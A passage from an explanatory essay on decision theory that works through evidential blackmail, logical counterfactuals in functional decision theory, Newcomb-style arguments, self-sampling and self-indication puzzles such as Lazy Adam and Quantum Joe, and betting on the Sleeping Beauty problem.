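These three problems do not distinguish EDT from updateful FDT, or updateless EDT from FDT. Soares and Fallenstein's "Evidential Blackmail" shows how an evidential agent can lose money by updating. The agent thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly, demands $100 million in exactly two cases: if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse.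 Once the demand arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so EDT favours paying and losing $100 million over refusing and losing $150 million.

An updateless agent compares the two rules before any message arrives. An agent that would pay loses $100 million whenever there is no scandal and $150 million whenever there is one:

0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

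An agent that would refuse loses money only if there is a scandal, so its expected loss is 0.004 × $150 million, or $0.6 million. Updateless EDT therefore refuses, although it uses only conditional probabilities. CDT also refuses, because paying would not undo a scandal. MacDermott and colleagues expect updateful FDT to differ from EDT in this kind of problem.

Updateless EDT and FDT can give different recommendations in versions of the smoking lesion. In Neal's version, the lesion makes people more likely to use a rule such as CDT, so following that rule is evidence of the lesion. Updateless EDT conditions on the rule and can therefore favour abstaining, whereas FDT sets the rule, which cuts the arrow from the lesion to it and favours smoking. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, and they note that philosophers question whether the smoking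 lesion is well defined.

### Supposing an impossible output

They look for a substitute because nobody can say how to measure a logical effect. A survey of similar agents could supply the probabilities EDT needs. A randomised trial could supply the ones CDT needs, if the predictor could not foresee the assignments. For updateless CDT, the trial would assign rules instead of acts. No corresponding experiment exists for FDT. An experimenter could replace the program that both twins run, but the twins would then be running a different program, and an FDT agent wants to know what would happen if its own program had a different output.

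Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, explains why it is strange to ask what would happen if a deterministic decision procedure selected a different act. Let f be the procedure, x the problem it faces, and b the act it selects, so that f(x) = b. To compare its options, the agent has to work out what would happen if f(x) were another act, c. But f(x) cannot be c, just as 6288 + 1048 cannot be anything other than 7336. A causal intervention describes something that could happen, such as someone forcing the agent to do c, whereas f(x) = c is logically impossible, and there is no accepted theory of what would follow from it.

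Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this is the main drawback of FDT. They regard the difficulty as technical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about the consequences of conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. Their formula takes a graph of logical dependencies as an input, just as CDT takes a causal graph, and they say that how to infer such a graph from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. They also consider letting the agent ask what would happen if it used a different procedure. That is at least possible, but it does not help, because the predictor studied the agent's actual procedure. To make the prediction match the act, the agent would have to imagine the predictor treating the actual procedure as though it behaved like the other one.

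*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes logical counterfactuals as "not yet mathematically well-defined" and avoids them. Its agent is uncertain about its own policy and believes that some other agents work in a similar way. When it conditions on an act, it revises its beliefs about its own policy and therefore about what those agents will do, so it can cooperate with a similar agent by ordinary Bayesian reasoning. Because this is a form of EDT, it doesn't answer the causal theorist's objection to choosing acts for what they indicate.

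A further objection concerns which correlations count as logical. Two calculators in Paris and Tokyo that work out the same sum must give the same answer, however they were built. If both happen to be pink, painting one green would leave the other pink. Yudkowsky and Soares want the agent to preserve the first kind of connection and ignore the second. Many predictors fit neither description. Neal's predictor relies on how often people of a certain background took one box, without modelling anyone's reasoning. If those people reasoned by the same procedure as the agent, a different output from that procedure would have changed their choices and therefore the prediction. If they reached the same choices in some other way, the prediction would have been the same. FDT could therefore recommend one box in the first case and both in the second, even though the predictor has the same record of correct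 predictions. Applying FDT requires knowing when two people are reasoning by the same procedure, which is much harder to determine for people than for calculators.

### Deciding before the prediction

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn came to support one-boxing while keeping CDT and without using logical counterfactuals. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) recalls that he had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976. He had accepted the usual explanation that two-boxers end up poorer because the predictor rewards irrationality, but it had come to sound "self-pitying" to him.

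His argument turns on the difference between deciding and acting. An ordinary causal graph of the problem has a variable for taking one box or two, but none for the beliefs, desires and intention that lead to it. Ellery Eells had added such a variable and placed an unknown common cause X behind it:

prediction ← X → decision → act

On this graph the tickle defence applies, so the agent should take both boxes. Spohn removes X and makes the decision itself the common cause:

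prediction ← decision → act

If this graph is correct, deciding to take one box causes the predictor to fill the opaque box. Every arrow is an ordinary causal arrow, so CDT recommends deciding to take one box and then taking it.

Spohn thinks his argument is clearest in Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if a brain scanner shows at midnight that you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours, and the money does not depend on whether you drink it. By noon you will have no reason to drink, so it seems that you cannot honestly intend to. Spohn replies that the scientist has asked you to decide before midnight, and that a real decision includes a refusal to reconsider. The decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and $10,000 outweighs a few hours of illness. He concludes that you should decide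 to drink, and that at noon you should drink without reconsidering.

This is hard to apply to Newcomb's problem because a person may hear about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them. Spohn suggests that in deliberating she discovers she was committed to one-boxing all along, much as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa before anybody asks them. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. Neal objects that it contradicts the common-sense idea that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion. If she can do that in front of the boxes, the decision that produces her act comes after the prediction, so it cannot have caused the prediction.

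But even a little confidence in Spohn's graph would change CDT's recommendation. Let w be the agent's credence that her decision is an earlier state that the predictor read with 90 percent accuracy. If it is, deciding on one box is worth $799,000 more than deciding on both; if not, it is worth $1,000 less. One box is better on average if w exceeds 0.00125, so CDT firmly recommends both boxes only if she is nearly certain that she is making up her mind only now.

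*Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also argues for one-boxing, but by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model. It presents this approach as closer to Nozick's story than Spohn's graphs are.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have always had a simpler argument. Everyone can foresee that people who take one box will, on average, end up much richer than people who take both. One-boxers take this as evidence that two-boxing is not the smart choice.

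Lewis replies that the predictor has arranged in advance to reward irrationality, which someone good at predicting behaviour can do. Two-boxers are poor because the boxes in front of them held almost nothing. He then considers whether a predictor could embarrass evidential theorists in the same way, by richly rewarding people who make a choice that EDT condemns. He argues that this story would contradict itself, because the predictor must convince the agent that it has predicted correctly and that a certain choice earns the reward. Making that choice would then be good news, so EDT would recommend it.

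Lewis's argument relies on the agent being unable to see the reward. When both boxes are transparent, the choice no longer gives the agent evidence about their contents, and the predictor can reward people for leaving $1,000 next to a full box, which EDT counts as irrational. EDT agents and CDT agents then both end up much poorer than agents who would leave the $1,000, so if being poorer refutes CDT, it refutes EDT too. In *Riches and Rationality*, a dialogue on the argument, a two-boxer first protests that her opponent had more money in front of her, and then reminds the opponent of a game with transparent boxes.

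FDT agents do well in both games, and Yudkowsky and Soares consider the argument from riches the most important argument for their theory. They accept that one can design a problem to reward any rule. A predictor might enrich only people who pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet, which would not make alphabetical choice rational. They think Newcomb's predictor is different because it rewards people for what they will do, however they decide, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

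A two-boxer can accept all this and deny that it is relevant to her choice once the boxes are full. The averages describe people who chose for themselves and faced different boxes. The higher income of one-boxers, like the higher cancer rate among smokers, is an observed difference between two groups, and we cannot infer from it what would happen if someone changed how people decide.

### Setting the decision theory

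Sjölander adds two variables to the structural equations, the decision theory an agent follows and the agent's own model of the situation. He then imagines a policy-maker who could get everyone to follow one theory, for example through education, and judges the theory by the average utility that would result. Saying that one theory does better than another is then a claim about the effect of intervening on which theory people follow.

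If the agents' models are correct and their decision theory affects their utility only through what they do, CDT does at least as well as EDT, and no theory does better than what Sjölander calls "personal decision theory" (PDT). A PDT agent chooses the act with the highest utility for itself, according to its model, whereas CDT as he defines it uses the average over the population. Suppose 60 percent of people would be happy only if they smoked and 40 percent only if they did not, and count happiness as 1 and unhappiness as 0. Under CDT, everyone smokes, and the average is 0.6. Under PDT, each person does what makes them happy, and the average is 1. Much of this advantage comes from information, because a correct PDT model contains everything about how an act would turn out for that agent. Sjölander suspects that some philosophers have meant something like PDT by "CDT".

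Neither result covers Newcomb's problem, where the predictor may detect which theory an agent follows. The theory then has a second route to the payoff:

decision theory → prediction → payoff

Sjölander mentions eye movements, body language and neural activity as possible signs. Let x be the small prize, z the large one, and P(two) the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing. If the policy-maker imposes CDT, everyone takes both boxes, and if she imposes EDT, everyone takes one. The averages are

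CDT: x + z × [1 − P(two | do(CDT))]

EDT: z × [1 − P(two | do(EDT))]

Write Δ for P(two | do(CDT)) − P(two | do(EDT)), the effect of the theory on the prediction. Subtracting the second average from the first leaves x − zΔ, so CDT does better exactly when

Δ < x / z

With the usual prizes, the threshold is 0.001. The same number appears in Lewis's condition for an EDT agent to take one box, but there it applies to the observed difference between one-boxers and two-boxers. Sjölander applies it to the difference an intervention would make. PDT also recommends two-boxing, and it performs as well as CDT if the predictor treats PDT and CDT agents alike.

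| Effect of the theory on the prediction (Δ) | Average under EDT minus average under CDT |
|---|---|
| 0 | −$1,000 |
| 0.001 | $0 |
| 0.01 | $9,000 |
| 0.8 | $799,000 |
| 1 | $999,000 |

The first row applies to a predictor that relies only on facts such as birthplace and height, which a course in decision theory would not change. It could be 90 percent accurate in the existing population and still give people who learned EDT no advantage. The fourth row applies to a predictor that is right nine times in ten, whichever theory people learned. Two-boxing wins by this measure only if the theory taught has very little effect on the prediction. Even a predictor that detected the theory in one case in a hundred would make EDT the better one to teach.

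The analysis depends on several assumptions. The agents' models must be correct, and the predictor must be accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box. Any two theories that recommend the same act for everyone must also lead to the same predictions, which rules out a predictor that finds CDT agents harder to read than PDT agents. If a theory could tell people to choose at random, it might beat both CDT and EDT. For instance, against a predictor that always forecasts the likelier act, people who took both boxes 49 percent of the time would find the million every time and average $1,000,490. (Nozick closed this loophole by having the predictor leave the box empty for anyone who randomises.)

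The formula also holds the predictor's method fixed. If one person in Toronto switched to EDT, Neal's predictor would make the same forecast for her as before. If everyone switched and the predictor then took new samples, it would predict one-boxing and fill the boxes. So Δ could be zero when one person switches and large when everyone does, and a policy-maker might have good reason to teach a theory that no individual would gain by adopting alone.

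The measure also assumes that the policy-maker acts before the prediction. A CDT agent in her position would use the same formula and would teach people to take one box if Δ were above 0.001. But the same agent would take both boxes if the predictor had already filled them. Sjölander's result shows which theory it would be best for people to have, and causal theorists have long accepted that this need not be the theory that identifies the rational act.

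## Evidence from one's place among all observers

In the cases so far, a gene, a predictor, an oracle or a shared procedure made an act evidence of something it did not cause. Some philosophers think an agent's place among all the people who will ever exist can do the same. If her choice affects how many people there will be, her having been born early may make that choice evidence of events she has no influence on.

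### Self-sampling and self-indication

In the version of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Incubator example in his *Observation Selection Theory*, a machine in an otherwise empty world tosses a fair coin. On heads, it creates two people in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. On tails, it creates only the person with the black beard. Each person knows this procedure and spends an hour in the dark before the lights come on and he sees his beard in a mirror.

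Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of the observers who actually exist in your reference class. The reference class is the set of observers you count yourself among, and for now it includes everybody. In the dark, each person's credence in tails is 0.5, because there would be someone in the dark either way. A black beard is certain on tails but has a probability of only one half on heads, so someone who sees that his beard is black should favour tails:

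P(tails | black beard) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3

The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that you should also favour hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they say exist. Heads produces twice as many people as tails, so in the dark the credence in tails is only 1/3. Seeing a black beard then brings it back to one half:

P(tails | black beard) = (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 1/2

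The doomsday argument applies SSA to birth rank, a person's position in the order of all human births. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* compares a future in which 100 billion people ever live with one in which 100 quadrillion do. A person is certain to be among the first 100 billion if the total is small, but has only a one in a million chance of it if the total is large. Under SSA, learning that she is among them therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the small total by a million. Under SIA, her existence has already multiplied the odds in favour of the large total by a million, so the two effects cancel.

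### Adam, Eve and the deer

Most people cannot influence humanity's total size. In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, Bostrom (2001) presented cases in which an agent does influence it. He analysed these cases further in *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*.

In "Serpent's Advice", Adam and Eve are the only people so far. They know that if Eve becomes pregnant, God will expel them from Eden and they will have billions of descendants. A serpent tells them not to worry, because if Eve conceives, they will have been the first two of billions of people, an extraordinary coincidence for random members of the human race. If she does not, they will be the only people who ever live, and their early birth needs no explanation. Even if the risk of pregnancy would ordinarily be one half, SSA reduces it to less than one in a billion.

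In "Lazy Adam", the couple have a foolproof way of producing a child, and Adam is tired of hunting. On any given morning, the probability that a wounded deer will limp past their cave is 1 in 10,000. Adam and Eve form the firm intention to have a child unless a deer comes. Suppose that if they have one, there will be 2 billion people in all. A random member of that population has a one in a billion chance of being one of the first two, and Adam knows that he is one of them. Under SSA, once he has formed the intention,

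P(deer | first two) = (0.0001 × 1) / (0.0001 × 1 + 0.9999 × 0.000000001) = 0.99999

Adam can rest and wait for the deer. In a third case, "Eve's Card Trick", the couple decide to have a child unless the queen of spades is on top of a pack that Adam has already shuffled. They can then be almost certain that the queen is on top, as though they had influenced the past.

SIA cancels the effect. If no deer comes, there will be a billion times as many people, so under SIA Adam's existence multiplies the odds against the deer by a billion. His early birth then divides those odds by a billion, so the probability of a deer stays at 1 in 10,000. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that no rival view can avoid the odd prediction. If a larger population is no more likely to include Adam, nothing offsets the evidence from his early birth.

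The prediction also depends on Adam being confident that nobody lives anywhere else. *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning* (2020) points out that people on other worlds would also belong to his reference class. If there were 200 billion of them, for example, 2 billion descendants would barely change the total, and the probability of a deer would rise only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.01 in 10,000.

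### A sign without a cause

Bostrom accepts that under SSA Adam should expect a deer after forming his intention, but denies that Adam can summon deer by thinking, though it looks as if he can. Adam's intention is a sign of the deer and not a cause, just as a falling barometer is a good sign of rain without causing it.

Even if a deer is very likely to come given that Adam forms the intention, it doesn't follow that a deer would come if he formed it. Bostrom evaluates that counterfactual with a simplified version of Lewis's theory, in which we imagine a world with the same laws and the same history up to the moment of the intention. The deer in that world are where they were going to be anyway, almost certainly not outside the cave. We can therefore say that Adam would have been disappointed if he had formed the intention. Adam can follow this reasoning but cannot adopt its conclusion, because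 it relies on our knowledge that billions of people came after him. If he knew that we would exist, he could be certain that his plan would fail.

On this account Adam is rational but almost certainly wrong. Bostrom doesn't count this against SSA, since any method of probabilistic reasoning misleads some people in unusual positions. He compares the case to a dungeon with 90 blue cells and 10 red ones, where no prisoner can see the colour of his own cell. If all 100 prisoners follow SSA, they all bet on blue and 90 win. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) makes a similar point about ordinary statistics, where a correct method can give a badly wrong answer if the sample is unlucky.

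*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* replies that Adam's confidence that the deer will appear seems unreasonable, whether or not he turns out to be wrong. It compares this to a theory on which people who feel lucky should be 90 percent confident of heads, which would be bad because feeling lucky is no reason for that confidence.

The dungeon is also a poor comparison. The prisoners' method succeeds nine times in ten, but if 10,000 first couples all formed Adam's intention, about one of them would see a deer. The method does even worse in a variant from *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning*, in which a couple who know pi to two decimal places resolve to have a child unless the fifth decimal digit is a 7. Under SSA they should be almost certain that the digit is a 7. But it is a 9, so every couple who tried this would be wrong.

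### Birth rank in a causal graph

Bostrom doesn't use causal graphs, but we can draw one for Lazy Adam:

intention → number of people ← deer

number of people → Adam's birth rank

The number of people is a common effect of the intention and the deer, which are otherwise independent. Adam doesn't know the number, but under SSA his birth rank is evidence about it. Knowing his rank therefore makes the intention evidence about the deer, just as a doctor's note about Fiona's illness would have made her lunch evidence about her dinner.

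The arrow into birth rank represents the assumption that Adam could have been any of the people who ever live, as though he had drawn his rank in a lottery with one ticket for each of them. It is not an ordinary causal arrow, because Adam was the first man before he formed any intention, and people born later do not make him first.

On that assumption, Adam's rank is exotic evidence, because it is evidence about something his choice affects, and he can obtain it without an oracle. As with the underweight baby, the probabilities depend on whether he sets the act before or after conditioning on the evidence.

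Setting the intention before conditioning on Adam's rank changes nothing, because the graph has no arrows into the intention to cut. When Adam then conditions on his rank, the probability of a deer is 0.99999 if he has the intention and 0.0001 if he doesn't, provided that without the intention the deer has no bearing on whether the couple have children. Treating the choice as an intervention doesn't remove the correlation, because the correlation comes from an effect of the choice, not a cause.

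To condition first, we must also assume that before taking his rank into account, Adam gives even odds to forming the intention, and that if he doesn't, there is an even chance of billions of descendants whatever the deer do. His rank makes billions of descendants so improbable that we can ignore that possibility.

| | Probability before considering rank | Chance that there are only ever two people | Product |
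|---|---|---|---|
| Intention, deer | 0.00005 | 1 | 0.00005 |
| Intention, no deer | 0.49995 | 0 | 0 |
| No intention, deer | 0.00005 | 0.5 | 0.000025 |
| No intention, no deer | 0.49995 | 0.5 | 0.249975 |

The products add up to 0.25005, and the two rows with a deer contribute 0.000075 of that. The probability of a deer given Adam's rank is therefore

0.000075 / 0.25005 = 0.0003

or 3 in 10,000. An intervention on the intention leaves this figure alone, because the intention has no effect on the deer. The figure is three times the ordinary one because the population stays small with a probability of three quarters if a deer comes, but only one quarter if none does. It also depends on what Adam expected of himself. If he had started out 90 percent sure that he would form the intention, it would be 19 in 10,000.

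EDT and CDT therefore disagree about the plan. Let a deer be worth +1 and expulsion from Eden −10. Under EDT, forming the intention is worth almost 1, because the deer will almost certainly come, and not forming it is worth about 0. Under CDT, forming the intention is worth about −10, because the deer will probably not come and the couple will then have to leave. If they don't form it, the chance of expulsion is at most even, so CDT recommends against the plan.

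One-boxers can point out that people who take one box usually leave with more money than people who take both. Adam's plan has no such defence, since nearly everyone who carried it out would lose Eden and get no venison.

Given the same table, Adam should be almost certain that he will not form the intention. The rows in which he does form it contribute only 0.00005 of the 0.25005, or about 2 in 10,000. This resembles a defence of SSA that *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* attributes to the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who suggested that people in these stories should not expect such situations to arise. The paper calls this defence strange too, because it makes Adam's expectations about his own behaviour depend on how many descendants the behaviour would give him.

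CDT doesn't rid Adam of the odd belief. If he forms the intention anyway, perhaps on a whim, and learns that he has, then under SSA he should be 99.999 percent sure that a deer will appear. SSA also affects the probabilities CDT uses beforehand. In Serpent's Advice, suppose the couple are equally likely to embrace or not, have no children if they don't, and would conceive half the time if they did. Conditioning on their being the first humans puts the risk that embracing would lead to pregnancy at one third. This is far more sensible than one in a billion, but still lower than the medical risk of one half.

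### The plan to stop gamma-ray bursts

Bostrom describes a plan similar to Adam's that people might one day be able to carry out. In 2100 an all-powerful and very stable world government, UN++, learns that a series of gamma-ray bursts may soon damage human settlements. Astronomers give each burst a 90 percent chance of happening. UN++ resolves that for every burst that happens, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the number of humans who will ever have lived by some factor m.

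Suppose there are ten possible bursts and m is 1,000. Under SSA, each burst makes a person's early birth rank 1,000 times less likely, so its probability falls to

(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1) = 0.009

The probability that none of the ten bursts happens rises from one in ten billion to about 0.91.

Bostrom does not think this case refutes SSA. The objection is that people may well be able to set up UN++, and if they did, they would have reason to expect the bursts to fail. It seems to follow that people can already prevent gamma-ray bursts, which is absurd. Bostrom rejects this inference because, as before, if nobody adopts the plan, it is still false that the bursts would have failed if somebody had. He also thinks anyone who accepts SSA should consider it astronomically unlikely that such a government will ever carry out the plan, since either we would need an incredible run of luck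 with the bursts or we would have to be among the very first of an enormous number of people.

Bostrom then considers what UN++ should do if it exists and accepts SSA. EDT recommends the plan if the bursts would be bad enough, because adopting it is strong evidence that they won't happen.

CDT's recommendation depends on what causation is. On most theories, the plan has no effect on distant stars even if every burst fails to happen, so CDT recommends against it. But on some theories, a long enough run of coincidences between the government's list and the failed bursts would count as causation. UN++ should then believe that if it adopts the plan, it will have prevented the bursts, and that if it doesn't, the plan would not have worked. Before deciding, UN++ has to estimate whether it can prevent the bursts, and its best evidence is what it expects to do. CDT therefore recommends whichever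 option UN++ expects to choose, as in the Nice Demon problem. Bostrom calls UN++'s case a "somewhat degenerate decision problem".

He contrasts it with his own "Meta-Newcomb" case, in which leaning towards either choice gives a CDT agent a reason to make the other. The predictor either has already filled the opaque box or will wait to see the choice and fill it accordingly. A second, very reliable predictor announces that either the agent will take both boxes and the first predictor will act afterwards, or the agent will take one box and the first predictor has already acted. If the agent leans towards taking both boxes, it concludes that its choice will determine the contents, which is a reason to take one. If it leans towards taking one box, it concludes that the contents are already fixed, which is a reason to take both.

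Price's test of whether a correlation should matter to someone making a decision counts against the UN++ plan, because governments assigned the plan at random would suffer as many bursts as governments without it.

### Quantum Joe

SSA can also conflict with known physical chances. In Bostrom's "Quantum Joe", an amateur scientist discovers that he is the only observer there has ever been. He builds a quantum device that outputs a digit from 0 to 9, each with a chance of one in ten. He connects it to a machine that will make 10,000 clones of him unless the digit is 0. If it is 0, there will never be anybody else. Joe knows the physics and knows that he is the first observer. Under SSA,

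P(zero | first observer) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/10,001) = 0.999

Joe should therefore be 99.9 percent confident of an event that he knows has a 10 percent chance. Under SIA, the 10,000 possible clones cancel the effect, so his credence is 10 percent.

Under Lewis's "Principal Principle", one should match one's credences to known chances unless one has "inadmissible" evidence, such as evidence from Satan's crystal ball. Bostrom argues that Joe's knowledge of which observer he is counts as inadmissible evidence. Chances summarise facts about the world but not where anyone is located in it, so information about one's own location can justify departing from them.

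This reply makes SSA consistent with the principle, but Joe's evidence differs from a crystal ball's. A crystal ball's image depends on how the event turns out, whereas Joe would have exactly the same evidence whichever digit the device was about to produce. His evidence favours zero only if he could have been one of the clones. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* gives a less exotic example, in which a device will destroy the world if a random number between 1 and 50 turns out to be 47, and humanity faces few other threats. People who accept the doomsday argument should expect 47 if enough people would otherwise live in the future.

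The philosopher John Leslie, who defends the doomsday argument, avoids some of these results because, as Bostrom reports, he thinks the reasoning works smoothly only if the future is already determined, or nearly so. This restriction would exclude Joe's device. Bostrom doesn't think determinism matters here, and adds that Serpent's Advice would be just as odd if Adam and Eve knew their world was deterministic.

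### Which assumption to give up

Rejecting EDT is not enough to avoid these conclusions. Adam's plan is attractive only to someone who accepts both SSA and EDT, so rejecting either removes the reason to adopt it. But Joe can simply watch his device without choosing anything, and under SSA he should still expect a zero. The odd predictions therefore come from SSA, at least with a reference class that includes everybody.

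Adopting SIA removes them, but SIA has a well-known problem. In Bostrom's "Presumptuous Philosopher", physicists are about to test whether the universe contains a trillion trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them the test is unnecessary, because the larger universe is already a trillion times more probable. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, proposes conditioning on everything one knows except which observer one is, which makes reference classes unnecessary. Brewer and colleagues object that this has the same problem. On one natural choice of starting probabilities, Neal's method would make a person 99.9 percent sure, merely because she exists, that more than one suitable planet in a thousand develops life. They restore the assumption that each observer is a random sample, and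 with it the 1/N factor (where N is the number of observers) that makes Adam expect a deer.

Both assumptions can therefore justify extreme confidence without any experiment. SSA seems worse in this respect, because it can override the known chance of an event that has not happened yet and, combined with EDT, it leads to plans that nearly always fail. The philosopher's confidence at least concerns a question whose answer is already fixed and on which the physical evidence favored neither side.

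Bostrom keeps a form of SSA and narrows the reference class. He divides each observer's life into brief "observer-moments" and allows the reference class to differ between moments. In Incubator, someone who has just seen his black beard may count himself only among people who know that they have a black beard. There is exactly one such person whether the coin landed heads or tails, so his credence in tails is 0.5, as it is under SIA. But his credence is also 0.5 while he is in the dark, so Bostrom avoids the philosopher's presumption as well. Adam can also leave out his descendants, who will already know whether the deer came. Bostrom thinks this is consistent with ordinary updating because a person who learns something about himself also loses a piece of information, since it is no longer true that he is in the dark.

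The class cannot be too narrow either. Suppose that on one theory, two of three rooms contain people with black beards and the third contains someone with a white beard, while on a rival theory the numbers are reversed. Someone who sees that he has a black beard should favour the first theory by two to one. But if he counts himself only among people with black beards, his beard is no evidence for either theory, since such people exist on both. He has to include people with white beards here and leave them out in Incubator, although he has learned the same thing about himself in both cases. It is hard to find a reason for this difference except that it gives the desired answers.

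*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* objects that narrowing the reference class ignores relevant evidence. Brewer and colleagues hold that the choice of class makes no difference as long as the class is large enough for the question, and that a smaller one gives wrong answers. Bostrom expects the choice to remain partly subjective, as a person's initial credences are. In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, he concludes that Adam and Eve, UN++ and Quantum Joe trouble only people who use a very inclusive class, and that the problem of defining the class is still partly unsolved.

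*Anthropic decision theory* (2011) traces SSA-like behaviour to what agents value. Suppose humanity will number 1,000 people if some event X happens and 10 if it does not. X has a probability of one half, and so does an unrelated event Y. An agent who cares about average welfare can choose a coupon that pays £1 if X happens or one that pays £1 if Y happens. A pound raises the average more when fewer people share it, so the first coupon is worth 0.5 × 1/1,000, or £0.0005, while the second is worth 0.5 × (0.5 × 1/1,000 + 0.5 × 1/10), or about £0.025. The agent therefore values the second coupon about 50 times as much. It still gives X a probability of one half, though an onlooker might think it expects humanity to die out early.

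## Choosing without knowing which copy or which moment one is

Adam and Quantum Joe know that they came first, but an agent who has copies, or who loses her memory, may not know on which of several occasions she is choosing. She reasons the same way on all of them, so her choice now is evidence of her choices on the others, although it does not cause them. This evidence affects the value of her options under EDT but not under CDT. Their value also depends on how likely she thinks it is that she is choosing on each occasion, and philosophers disagree about how she should assign those probabilities too.

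### Sleeping Beauty

The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga discussed in 2000. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a drug makes her forget the Monday waking. Nothing in the room shows what day it is. Beauty knows all this. The problem is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads.

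Halfers say Sleeping Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2, because that was her credence on Sunday and she has learned nothing since. She always knew she would wake at least once. Thirders say it should be 1/3, because a third of her wakings would follow heads if the researchers repeated the experiment many times. When the reference class is the set of her possible wakings, SSA gives 1/2 and SIA gives 1/3.

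Both answers have drawbacks. A thirder's credence in heads drops from 1/2 to 1/3 overnight, although nothing unexpected happens. A halfer's credence in heads rises to 2/3 if a researcher tells her that it is Monday, just as a black beard raises the credence in tails under SSA in Incubator. The researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, and she would then be two-thirds confident that a fair coin will land heads. "Double halfers" keep the credence at 1/2 before and after the news, but they must give up the ordinary rule of updating.

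Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, argues for thirding by analogy with a case in which Beauty has a lucid dream on each day. Schwarz, a halfer, thinks the answer depends on whether rationality includes norms that tie a person's present beliefs to her earlier ones. If it does, he finds halving most plausible, and if not, thirding. Beauty cannot fully obey such norms, because on tails she is bound to lose what she learned on Monday. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, therefore investigates which fallback norms apply to such an agent.

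### Four prices for one bet

Bets might seem a good way to settle the matter, but a bet tests Beauty's decision theory along with her credence. At each waking, let her pay c for a ticket worth 1 if the coin landed tails. On Sunday she can work out what a plan of always buying is worth. If the coin lands tails she gains 1 − c twice, and if it lands heads she loses c once:

0.5 × 2(1 − c) − 0.5 × c = 1 − 1.5c

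The best plan ex ante is therefore to buy at any price up to 2/3.

Once awake, a CDT agent considers only the ticket in front of her, because buying it has no effect on what she does on the other day. An EDT agent treats buying as evidence that she also buys on the other day, if there is one, so she counts two tickets on tails.

| Pairing | Value of buying at a waking | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
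| CDT with thirding | 2/3 × (1 − c) − 1/3 × c | 2/3 |
| EDT with halving | 1/2 × 2(1 − c) − 1/2 × c | 2/3 |
| EDT with thirding | 2/3 × 2(1 − c) − 1/3 × c | 4/5 |
| CDT with halving | 1/2 × (1 − c) − 1/2 × c | 1/2 |

Tails should get double weight because it involves two tickets. Thirding doubles the weight through the credence, and EDT doubles it through the payoff. An evidential thirder does both, so she gives tails four times the weight of heads. She therefore buys at a price of 0.75 and loses 0.125 per experiment on average. A causal halfer does neither, so she refuses at 0.6, although always buying at that price would have gained her 0.10 per experiment on average.

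A bookmaker can exploit such errors with a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together lose her money whatever happens. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) describes one that Hitchcock published in 2004. On Sunday Beauty can pay 15 for a bet that returns 30 on tails, and at each waking she can pay 10 for a bet that returns 20 on heads. A causal halfer considers each bet fair, and would want them all at a slightly better price. But she loses 5 overall either way, since on heads she gains 10 and loses 15, and on tails she gains 15 and loses 10 twice. An evidential halfer refuses the waking bets because she weighs a gain of 10 on heads against a loss of 20 on tails.

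In 2010 the philosopher Briggs generalised this result. Write P(W) for the chance of a possible course of events W, N for the number of times Beauty wakes in it, and X for what a single bet gains her there. Causal thirders and evidential halfers both accept a bet offered at every waking exactly when

Σ P(W) × N × X > 0

The thirder gets N from her credence, while the halfer gets it from her payoff. Briggs proved that Beauty is safe from Dutch books if she bets this way. Briggs concludes that the right credence depends on which decision theory is right, so that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. A halfer can therefore answer Hitchcock by giving up CDT, at least for this problem, as *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) does.

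Thirders also face an apparent Dutch book, but the bookmaker needs to know more than Beauty does. On Sunday he sells her a bet on heads that costs 15 and returns 30 if she wins, and on Monday he sells her a bet on tails that costs 20 and returns 30 if she wins. She loses 5 however the coin lands. He has to know that it is Monday, because if he also sold her the second bet on Tuesday, she would gain 5 if the coin landed tails. If she knew that he made the offer only on Mondays, she could infer the day from it and would refuse. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* denies that a halfer's vulnerability to a genuine Dutch book shows her to be irrational.

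### The absentminded driver

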